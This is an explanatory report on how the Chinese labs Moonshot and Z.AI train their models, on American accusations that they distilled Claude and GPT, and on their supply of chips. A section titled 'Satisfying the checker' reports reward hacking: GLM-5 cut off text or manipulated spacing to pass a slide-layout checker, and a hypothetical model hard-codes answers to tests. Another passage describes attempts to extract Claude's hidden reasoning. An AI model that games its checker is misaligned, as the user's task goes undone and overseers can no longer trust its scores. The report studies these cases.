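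Z.AI had taken a similar route a year earlier with GLM-4.5. It trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. Each began with a small set of worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning. The researchers collected millions of the experts' answers, filtered out the bad ones and trained a single model on the rest. This is distillation from Z.AI's own models. The training data included answers with and without written reasoning, so the final model could either write out its reasoning first or answer immediately.

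When Z.AI's researchers removed the half of the training prompts that produced the shortest answers, results in mathematics and science improved by 2% to 4%. Training on four answers to each of the remaining hard prompts added another 1% to 2%. In a separate experiment on science questions, a small set of examples checked by experts worked much better than a mixture of good and bad examples.

Another experiment contradicted earlier advice to begin reinforcement learning with short answers and raise the limit gradually. The small test model, which could already write answers of 64,000 tokens, did better when trained with the full length from the start. Under a shorter limit, it lost some of its ability to write long answers, and its scores never fully recovered.

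The agent expert practiced searching the web and fixing real software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If it wrote a tool call in the wrong format, the attempt ended at once with a score of zero. When progress stalled, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on the agent's answers, then resumed reinforcement learning on that copy with harder tasks.

All this ran on *slime*, Z.AI's open-source software for reinforcement learning. One part of slime generates attempts, another updates the model, and a data store connects the two. For short problems, both parts can take turns on the same chips. This works badly for agents, because one attempt may take a few minutes and another several hours, and the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. Slime therefore uses two separate groups of chips for agents. One group keeps generating attempts while the other trains on the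 finished ones, and the first group periodically receives the updated parameters.

### What GLM-5 changed

With this method, the model may change several times during a single attempt. GLM-5's training handles this in much the same way as K2.5's, by ignoring tokens whose probabilities have changed too much. It also discards attempts that began with too old a version of the model. If a sandbox crashes, the software drops the attempt so that the crash doesn't count against the model. GLM-5's system could run more than 1,000 attempts at once.

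Small details caused some of the hardest problems. GLM-5's sparse attention covers only some of the earlier tokens, and the fastest software for picking them didn't always pick the same ones twice. The training software could therefore use different tokens from the ones the model had used during the attempt. With some versions, performance collapsed after a few training steps. Z.AI switched to a slower method that always picks the same tokens, and the problem went away.

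GLM-5 went through reinforcement learning for reasoning first, then for agents, then for general conversation. Each stage can damage what the model learned in the one before, so Z.AI finished with another kind of distillation. In GLM-4.5, the final model had copied text that the experts wrote. GLM-5 writes its own text, and earlier versions of the model act as teachers that score each token:

$$\hat A = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\text{student}}}$$

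If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. The student gets a score for every token instead of one at the end, and is corrected on the mistakes it actually makes. Moonshot used the same general approach to combine K3's nine experts.

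Z.AI has published much less about how it trained GLM-5's successors.

### Why practice environments are scarce

An environment is a task together with everything needed to attempt and check it. For a software repair, that means the old code, the other programs it depends on, a sandbox and working tests. For GLM-5, Z.AI built more than 10,000 such repair environments in nine programming languages, using real bug reports and programmers' fixes. It built thousands more for command-line tasks. In one method, an agent read a technical web page, wrote a task based on it and revised the task until it passed automatic checks.

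Z.AI used knowledge graphs, Tang's old specialty, to create search tasks for training. Its software built a graph from more than two million web pages, picked out chains of linked facts and turned them into questions. It threw out any question that a model without tools could answer even once in eight tries, and any that a simple search agent could solve in a few steps.

In its half-year results in August 2026, Z.AI told investors that algorithms and computing power were no longer the only bottlenecks, according to 信報財經新聞's *智譜半年虧損輕微收窄至20億人民幣*. The company said the number, variety and complexity of environments now directly determined what a model could learn, and that it would focus its next investments there.

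In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing more from a task it already solves every time, so improving it requires new and harder tasks. The tasks also need to vary, because a model that has only repaired Python programs may not learn to run a database. The web has plenty of text to copy but few ready-made tasks with reliable tests.

Still, *GLM-4.5* tests the effects of task difficulty and quality, so it doesn't show how much a model gains from ten times as many environments. The result with the science questions suggests that adding poor environments could make a model worse. Z.AI was also still short of chips, and more environments would mean more attempts to run on them.

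### Satisfying the checker

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker measures, which may not be what the user wants. In the restaurant ratings example, a model could write code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers, earning the full reward without fixing the bug. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Both companies describe models that exploited flaws in how they were scored. Moonshot's orchestrator created many idle sub-agents. When Z.AI trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides, the checker measured whether everything fitted on the page, and the model learned to cut off long text or manipulate the spacing. Z.AI changed the software that displayed the slides so that these tricks no longer worked. The share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92%, and human judges preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's 67.5% of the time.

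These fixes address the tricks that researchers have noticed. For work without a clear right answer, both companies use language models as judges, which can also be exploited. Z.AI combines fixed rules with two kinds of AI judge, one of which gives steadier scores but is easier to exploit. Moonshot uses several sets of criteria, so that satisfying one set isn't enough. Z.AI saw no clear evidence of reward hacking over about 1,000 steps of training GLM-4.5 to follow instructions, which is reassuring but covers only one type of task.

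### Tang's memo

Tang sent his "Touch High" memo to Z.AI's staff in July 2026, two days after the company's share sale. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes it as a short letter that commits the company's resources to four priorities over the next two years. Much of the commentary's explanation comes from a longer post Tang published on X in May.

Tang compared current models to well-informed consultants who answer one question at a time. For **long tasks**, he wants something closer to an employee, who can take a goal, break it into steps and work on it for hours or weeks. His example was a hacker looking for a flaw in a program, who has to set up a test system, try different attacks and rule out false alarms. A model may be less talented than the best hackers, but thousands of copies of it can work around the clock.

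**Systems of autonomous agents** would divide up work as a company does, with some agents planning and others writing code, testing it or checking other agents' work. In 2025 Tang talked about companies with one human employee, and by 2026 he was talking about companies with none. Moonshot's swarm is an early step in this direction, but its orchestrator assigns fairly separate tasks. A company of agents would also need rules for what each agent may do and a way to stop agents from reinforcing one another's mistakes.

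Tang called **full self-training** the hardest and most tempting approach. A model would write the training code, produce the data, run the experiments and design the next round. One method is self-play, in which a model sets problems and solves them while another model marks the answers. This already works in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can verify the result. It would also ease the shortage of environments and save engineers' time, though it may not save any computing power.

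**Safety governance** is on the list because the other three make mistakes more dangerous. An agent that works for weeks can act on an error many times before anyone notices. Tang wants to build ethical and legal norms into training, instead of only adding filters afterward. He also proposed spending on the order of 10 billion (presumably yuan) to study what happens inside a model when it reaches a decision, a field called interpretability. That would be nearly five times what Z.AI spent on all research in the first half of 2026, so it is better to treat the figure as an ambition until the company publishes a budget.

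The memo's first goal is hard to reach with the methods described above. In GLM-5's reasoning training, Z.AI had the model attempt each problem 32 times. If a task takes a week, 32 attempts take more than seven months of agent time and produce only 32 scores. The companies will probably have to train on shorter tasks and hope that the skills carry over, or find ways to score the work partway through.

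### How long a task can they finish?

Z.AI built its own test of realistic programming work for GLM-5. To create the chained tasks, it split large changes that programmers had made to real software into steps, each building on the last. In the vending-machine test, which was developed outside Z.AI, a model runs a simulated business for a year.

| Test | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
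| Finding information in a large codebase | 47.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Chained programming tasks | 43.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| Server-side programming | 19.6% | 25.8% | 26.9% |
| React websites that met every requirement | 17.2% | 34.6% | 39.7% |
| Vending-machine business, final balance | $2,377 | $4,432 | $4,967 |

GLM-5 clearly improved on GLM-4.7. It came close to Claude Opus 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models, on most of these tests but was well behind on the chained tasks. When building React websites, it met 71% of the individual requirements, slightly more than Claude, but only about a third of its sites met every requirement.

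Small errors add up in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of 20-step tasks but less than 1% of 500-step tasks. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, which is why Z.AI kept failed steps in GLM-5's training examples without teaching the model to imitate them.

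Memory is another limit. Z.AI's researchers found that GLM-5 became substantially less accurate once its context passed about 100,000 tokens, half its maximum. Hiding all but the last five tool results raised its BrowseComp score from 55.3% to 62.0%. When the software also cleared the whole history each time it grew too long, the score rose to 75.9%. The ability of these models to finish long tasks therefore depends partly on the software that manages their context.

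Later models have probably improved on these results, since GLM-5 dates from February 2026. 字母榜 reports that Ali Ghodsi, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, had more than 3,000 engineers do the same work with GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. The results were similar, and a task cost $1.28 with GLM-5.2 and $1.94 with Claude. This is good evidence that GLM-5.2 is useful in everyday programming, but a task that costs about a dollar is much smaller than weeks of research.

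Research is also harder to check than code. A test suite can show within minutes whether a repair works, while experts may need months to agree on whether a research result is correct and worth having. The weeks-long research that the Journal mentioned is still only a hope for Z.AI's next flagship.

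## How much do they owe to copying American models?

Moonshot and Z.AI need worked examples, difficult tasks and reliable graders to train their agents, and a stronger model can supply all three. Anthropic and the US government say both companies took such material from American models without permission.

Distillation, the technique at issue, is ordinary. Z.AI used it on its own models when it merged GLM-4.5's experts into one. The dispute is over whose model is distilled and whether its owner agreed.

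### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google gave distillation its name in a 2015 paper. They called the model that supplies the knowledge the *teacher* and the one that learns from it the *student*. In the fullest kind of distillation, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The penalty for one position in the text is

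$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\ln p_{\text{student}}(v)$$

where *v* runs through all the tokens the models know. The penalty is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

An outsider who pays for a model through an API normally gets only its text. The student then has to treat each token *y* that the teacher wrote as the right answer, as in ordinary training:

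$$L_{\text{text}} = -\ln p_{\text{student}}(y)$$

Suppose the text so far is "After three days of heavy rain, the river", and the next word can only be one of three. The student model wrongly gives freezing a higher probability than flooding.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Target with full probabilities | Target after the teacher writes "rose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
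| flooded | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| froze | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

With the full probabilities, the student's penalty is 1.12 and could fall to 0.90. Training raises "flooded" and lowers "froze," which corrects the student's mistake of ranking "froze" higher. Training on the written answer raises "rose" and lowers both of the others, so it doesn't teach the student their correct order. If the teacher finished the sentence a thousand times, it would write "flooded" about 300 times and "froze" about 100 times. The student could therefore learn the same proportions from written answers, but it would need many more of them.

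Hinton's team showed how much a network can learn from the small probabilities. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits using a larger network's probabilities, but left out every picture of a 3. After one adjustment for how common 3s are, the small network recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from pictures of 2s and 8s that the larger network had given a small probability of being a 3.

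### What written answers can teach

A model can readily learn habits from another model's written answers when those habits show up in the text, such as making a plan, testing a program before handing it over or going back after an error. It learns a fact this way only if somebody asked the other model about it. The answers don't contain that model's parameters, design or training software, and the model being trained still has to be capable enough to learn from them.

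The most valuable text is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it shows each step. American companies often withhold this reasoning or return only a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes attempts to get around this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

The same statement describes two other uses of a teacher model. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic says laboratories also use Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. In both cases the student model works out its own solutions, so it isn't limited to copying the teacher's. Z.AI says it is short of both tasks and graders.

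### The accusations

In that statement, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, which it said had targeted reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and had later tried to reconstruct Claude's written reasoning. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly gained access through resellers and networks of false accounts.

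Z.AI was not among the three. To Vima's copy of the Journal's profile says Anthropic had accused both companies by August, but gives no date for the charge against Z.AI. Two documents from the months in between don't settle the date. In an April memo to federal agencies, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, blamed mostly China-based actors for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns," according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate banking committee, but its complaint was about Alibaba, as 葉 (2026) reported in *美AI巨頭指控中企竊取模型 智譜AI逆勢崛起擬雙重上市*.

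On September 8, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named Z.AI in a joint advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation, along with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun. They alleged that Moonshot had been distilling American models since at least mid-2025, using GPT-4o data to train K2 and "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. In a single sentence about Z.AI, they alleged that it had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Stan (2026) also reported this allegation in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

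Two days later Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude over the previous eight months. The report attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Z.AI among them under its older name, Zhipu. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five of the seven. The daily averages in the last column are calculated from those figures.

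| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

While the campaigns lasted, Z.AI and Moonshot sent Claude a similar number of requests a day. Z.AI's total is smaller mainly because Anthropic counted it over a much shorter time.

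According to 财新网, Anthropic also accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi of misusing their own users' data. ClawBeat mentions laboratories that fed users' conversations into Claude, or quietly passed customers' requests on to it. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) adds that the campaign linked to Moonshot used Claude to analyze surveillance-camera images.

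### What the accusers have shown

Anthropic has explained how it identified the companies, but has not published the records. It matched internet addresses and payment or account details, and in some cases other American companies had seen the same users on their own systems. For Moonshot, the details attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. That claim is specific and would be risky to make up, but outsiders can't check it. The only sample prompt in the February statement is Anthropic's own approximation, a harmless-looking instruction to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic says it recognized the copying because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such prompts.

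An exchange with Claude also doesn't necessarily become a training example. Moonshot's engineers could have been comparing Claude with Kimi or using Claude to write their own software. The agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal programming. Anthropic says the prompts looked different from normal use, and it is probably right about much of the traffic, but it can't see what a laboratory in Beijing did with the answers.

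The agencies showed even less. They listed models and skills but published no prompts, accounts or matching passages from Chinese training data. They may have secret evidence, which would be normal for the NSA. But their dates for DeepSeek have an obvious problem. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025. Later updates to R1 and V3 could explain some of the other models on the list, but not those two.

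The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and use, so training on its output is hardly theft. The list also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model whose output would have done little to improve Kimi.

The charge about Fable 5 and K3 could be true, but the timing was tight. Fable 5 came out on June 9, became unavailable on June 12 and returned on July 1, and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. That gave Moonshot about 18 days to collect the data. It would have come too late for pretraining, but perhaps in time for the final stages of training. Anthropic says one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and this may be the same case.

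The dates make it hard to argue that the campaign Anthropic measured at Z.AI produced GLM-5.2. If the campaign's 17 days were consecutive and fell in both June and July, they began on June 15 at the earliest. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing center, gives June 16 as the model's release date. The data could have helped with GLM-5.3 in August. Z.AI may also have collected other data earlier, which would be consistent with the agencies' charge about GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

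### The replies

Neither Moonshot nor Z.AI has publicly defended itself. TechInformed found no response from Moonshot in February, the Journal reported that neither company had commented by August, and Stan found that none of the six companies had responded to the agencies. They may have reasons other than guilt for staying silent. Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and a detailed denial could create legal trouble if any part of it turned out to be wrong. But the companies know where their training data came from and could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing that information.

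On September 9 a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson answered for them, calling the American claims groundless and threatening countermeasures if Washington used the claims to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. This defends the technique well, but the agencies and Anthropic had already called distillation legitimate in itself, and the ministry's reply doesn't address the false accounts.

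Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private. US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation republished by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The regulators defended it as standard and made no firm promises, but said they were open to acting in cases of intellectual-property theft.

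Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, responded to the June accusation against Alibaba by accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic does have an interest in the dispute, since it competes with these companies and argues that distillation makes US chip controls look less effective than they are.

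Employees of Chinese model developers told the Journal that distillation is common around the world, though some Chinese companies may use it more aggressively than American ones. Elon Musk, for example, confirmed in federal court that his company xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, according to 葉. His admission supports the charge of a double standard, although it doesn't show whether xAI used distillation on a similar scale.

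### Is it illegal?

Distillation breaks the terms that customers accept, though Reuters notes that it is not illegal in itself. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training a competing system without permission. A company can close the accounts of customers who break such terms or sue them for breach of contract, but this is hard when the customer is in Beijing and uses a reseller's account.

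How a company gets access may be more serious. ClawBeat's summary of Anthropic's report mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, but it doesn't say that Moonshot or Z.AI used them. Using them would be a crime whatever the data was for. The American officials in Chengdu warned that some of the data collection could amount to intellectual-property theft, but no court has endorsed that position in a case against either company.

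Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in Fortune that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors over the books it used to train Claude. The judge found that training on books was lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The argument over distillation is similar, since the training may be legal even if the method of getting the material isn't.

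The US government has so far relied mostly on coordination. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House plans to share information with AI companies about distillation campaigns and is looking for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The agencies recommended that companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

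### How much does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side is neutral, and neither offered a measurement. The agencies went further, calling distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, but they inferred this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show how much the companies wanted the data but don't establish how much it improved their models.

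Experiments with smaller models show that the gains from copying can be very large. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 compares two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After long reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0% of the problems on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. When trained instead to imitate R1's written solutions, it solved 72.6%. For a small developer with access to a much stronger model, copying was also cheaper.

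It may not take much data, either. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same size on 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini, and its AIME score rose from 27% to 50%. With 59,000 examples it reached 53%, just one more problem out of 30. The model had clearly learned most of the relevant mathematics already, and the examples taught it to reason at length. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University worked on a similar scale in November 2024. Reuters reports that they turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages.

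Anthropic's figures look more serious when compared with these results than with the amount of data used in pretraining. DeepSeek's experiment used just 800,000 examples, so even if most of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges were useless or were single steps in long agent tasks, Moonshot would have had plenty of material for fine-tuning. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would come to 46 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the 15.5 trillion that K2 was pretrained on.

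The same DeepSeek report also shows the limits of copying. DeepSeek trained models of different sizes on its 800,000 examples, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 28.9% of the AIME problems. Because the training examples were the same, the difference in scores came from the base models. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

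Moonshot and Z.AI had to build those base models themselves. Moonshot could not have learned from Claude's answers how to keep K2's attention scores under control, nor could Z.AI have learned from them how to train on attempts that take hours to finish. The linear attention in Kimi K3 is in the published weights, where anyone can examine it, and public papers document its development. The finished models might still have been worse without American data, but distillation can't explain a large part of what the companies built, including most of what makes their models cheap to run.

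Anthropic's figures also fit poorly with the idea that copying decides who does best. Alibaba allegedly sent Claude more than six times as many requests as Moonshot from May to July, yet GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 were the leading open-weight models that summer. The comparison is rough, because some of the data may have gone into later models and Alibaba may have used it badly.

Distillation probably helped the two companies most with coding and agents. The alleged campaigns targeted these skills, which are hard to teach without good tasks and examples and which brought in most of the new revenue in 2026. The evidence doesn't show that distillation was the main reason for the companies' success, but calling it just one factor may understate its role in this part of the business.

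Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test. In October, EconoTimes reports, the company said they had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99% and the reasoning they could extract by a factor of 10 to 100. If the safeguards work that well and Chinese coding models keep up through 2027, the American official's explanation will look much weaker, although the laboratories could also keep up by switching to other American models or using data they already have. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because a shortage of chips could also cause one.

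### Published research and returning researchers

The Journal's term "imitation" also covers following American research, which doesn't require false accounts. Z.AI set out to match GPT-3 after OpenAI had shown what it could do, and Moonshot built on an optimizer that an American researcher had published for anyone to use. A laboratory that knows an approach works can skip the experiments that failed, even if it doesn't know the details. Laila Khawaja, an analyst at Gavekal Technologies, told the Journal that American companies spend much more on exploratory research, while Chinese ones pursue "cost-efficiency to the extreme."

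Z.AI followed American products too, from ChatGPT to Claude. This kind of imitation is normal in any industry. It may have saved Z.AI more than distillation did, though nobody has tried to estimate how much.

The Journal reports that Tencent hired two Tsinghua graduates who had worked at OpenAI, and that ByteDance brought back a Google researcher and built a powerful video generator within a year. It names no comparable hire at Z.AI or Moonshot. Moonshot got its American experience mainly from founders such as Yang and Wu Yuxin, who returned to start a company and so can hardly be called hires from US labs. Z.AI's early models came largely from people Tang had trained at Tsinghua.

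### American products built on Kimi and GLM

American companies also build on the Chinese models. Cursor used Kimi to help make its Composer 2 coding agent, and DoorDash used K2.6 for some of its simpler work. Thinking Machines distilled K2.5, using it to generate early training data for its own model. This caused no scandal because Moonshot had published the weights for others to use.

There is less public evidence of American products built on GLM. The best-known case is the comparison with Claude at Databricks, which shows that its engineers use GLM at work, but not that Databricks built a product on it.

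Building on Moonshot's models isn't equivalent to training on Claude's answers, because Moonshot chose to give its weights away, whereas Anthropic sells access to Claude on the condition that customers don't train rivals with it. But if Moonshot trained K2.5 partly on Claude's answers, as Anthropic's February accusation suggests it may have, then Thinking Machines and Cursor, whose coding agent competes with Anthropic's, got some of Claude's abilities secondhand.

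## Where does their computing power come from?

A company needs chips to train a model on distilled answers. Moonshot and Z.AI have both relied on Nvidia chips, and the US has restricted sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022. Neither company publishes an inventory of its chips, so most of what outsiders know comes from American officials, unnamed insiders and remarks to investors.

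### Why chips set the limit

Pretraining Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A thousand H100s would therefore need about three months for one run, while 5,000 would need two and a half weeks. A company with 5,000 could train five versions of a model in the time a rival with 1,000 took to train one.

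Serving customers takes chips away from training. Kimi K3 needs a group of at least 64 chips, and each group can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a successful launch can slow down work on the next model.

The Journal estimates that Chinese developers are at about a fifth of the American level in high-end chips and less than a fifth in investment. The chip figure comes from some researchers at Alibaba and Z.AI describing their own allotments, and the investment figure, from Jefferies, covers a whole industry, so neither measures Z.AI or Moonshot as a company. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the most critical gap was in chips, not people, according to To Vima. The need for chips is also growing, because several Chinese developers are building models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, roughly two to four times the size of K3.

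### Nvidia chips within the controls

Tang's team finished training GLM-130B on Nvidia A100s in July 2022, three months before the first US controls on exporting such chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China. It calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which kept it within the rules. Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, according to the model's technical report. The US restricted H800 exports to China in October 2023, but chips already there could still be used.

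In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H800. Since January 15, 2026, US officials have considered such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists some of the conditions, including enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the US and safeguards against remote use. Arab News reported that shipments were still stalled early in the year. Saif Khan, a White House technology official under President Biden, told the outlet that H200s would be a "lifeline" because China makes far too few AI chips of its own.

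### Z.AI on the Entity List

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.AI on the Entity List, saying that its research helped modernize China's military. Suppliers now need a license to sell the company any American technology covered by export rules, and the department normally refuses to grant one. Z.AI said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

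The listing probably made little difference to Z.AI's supply of the best chips, since no Chinese company could buy those without a license. It mattered more for weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20, which other Chinese companies could still buy freely for a few more months. It didn't clearly stop Z.AI from renting computing power in other companies' data centers. The listing did not cripple Z.AI, which has since gone public and increased its revenue fivefold in a year. But the company has been short of computing power since February 2026, and outsiders can't tell how much of the shortage is due to the listing.

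### Chinese chips

Z.AI told 第一财经 that it runs its models cheaply on Chinese chips, using around 100,000 cards. On the August earnings call, Xiao Lei, the secretary of its board, said that Z.AI has its own clusters, rents others and buys computing as a service. Xiao thinks the open question about Chinese chips is now whether they make economic sense, not whether they work. Xiao also warned that the total number of cards is a poor measure of real capacity, which depends on how many are installed, run reliably for long periods and produce usable tokens. Z.AI's own figure of 100,000 has the same limitation.

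Using a model on Chinese chips is much easier than training it on them, and Z.AI has made different claims for different models:

- **GLM-130B (2022):** Adapted for Huawei's Ascend 910, but trained on Nvidia chips.
- **GLM-Image (January 2026):** Z.AI said it trained this image generator entirely on Huawei chips.
- **GLM-5 (February 2026):** The technical report describes adapting the model to run on chips from seven Chinese makers, including Huawei.

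GLM-Image is far smaller than GLM-5, so it is weak evidence that Huawei's chips can handle a flagship model. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to work in step, and a fault in one can hold up all the others. When a company serves customers, a fault affects only the small group of chips running one copy of the model. Xiao said Z.AI's computing covers every stage from pretraining to serving, but did not say which chips do which job. Z.AI most likely uses Chinese chips to serve many of its customers, which leaves more of the Nvidia chips free for training.

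### Moonshot's rented chips

Citing a Reuters investigation, 陳 (2026) reported in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* that Moonshot trains on rented computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. This was a large gap in the controls until November 2026. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, called it a loophole because American law didn't restrict cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers.

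The law treated buying and renting chips differently. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said in guidance that exporters needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. But it did not require genuine data-center operators who otherwise followed the rules to stop their existing work.

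Reports in the second half of 2026 linked Moonshot to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips in four places:

| Place | Chips | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | GB300 servers, number unknown | A White House official says Moonshot used them |
| Europe | At least 8,000 | Moonshot looked for suppliers |
| China | 32 servers with B300 chips | Moonshot disputes the documents |
| Indonesia | $150 million worth of access | Moonshot canceled the deal |

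The European figure comes from CNBC, as Dobler (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa*. Moonshot mainly wanted these chips to serve customers but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

The deal in China is the smallest whose size is known, at about 256 chips if each server has the usual eight, but it may be the most legally awkward. The US bans sales of the B300 to China, so someone would have had to bring the servers in despite the ban. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg relied on documents whose accuracy Moonshot disputes.

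### The accusation about K3

On July 22, 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models." *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* puts the claim more strongly, saying Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted chips. His post did name K3, but in a separate accusation that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5.

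The post gave no evidence about the servers. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), The Information later reported that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive for K3. That report supports the general idea but doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law. The exporter needed a license if Moonshot bought the servers, as "acquired" suggests, but the arrangement may have been legal that summer if Moonshot rented time on a Thai operator's machines.

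Moonshot did not immediately respond, and a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded," according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Moonshot denied the distillation charge that month, telling Chinese media that K3's performance came from original improvements to the model's architecture, but the denial did not address the chips. The Journal missed this denial when it wrote in August that neither company had commented.

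Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and putting it on a trade blacklist. The same week, Leo Schwartz of The Information reported that BIS was formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot had access to advanced American chips.

### The rule of November 19

The Commerce Department closed much of the rental loophole with a new rule that took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls. The public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

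The rule regulates the supply of chips rather than their rental. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced American chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is around 750 H100s. KIberblick puts it at 330 of the newer B200s.

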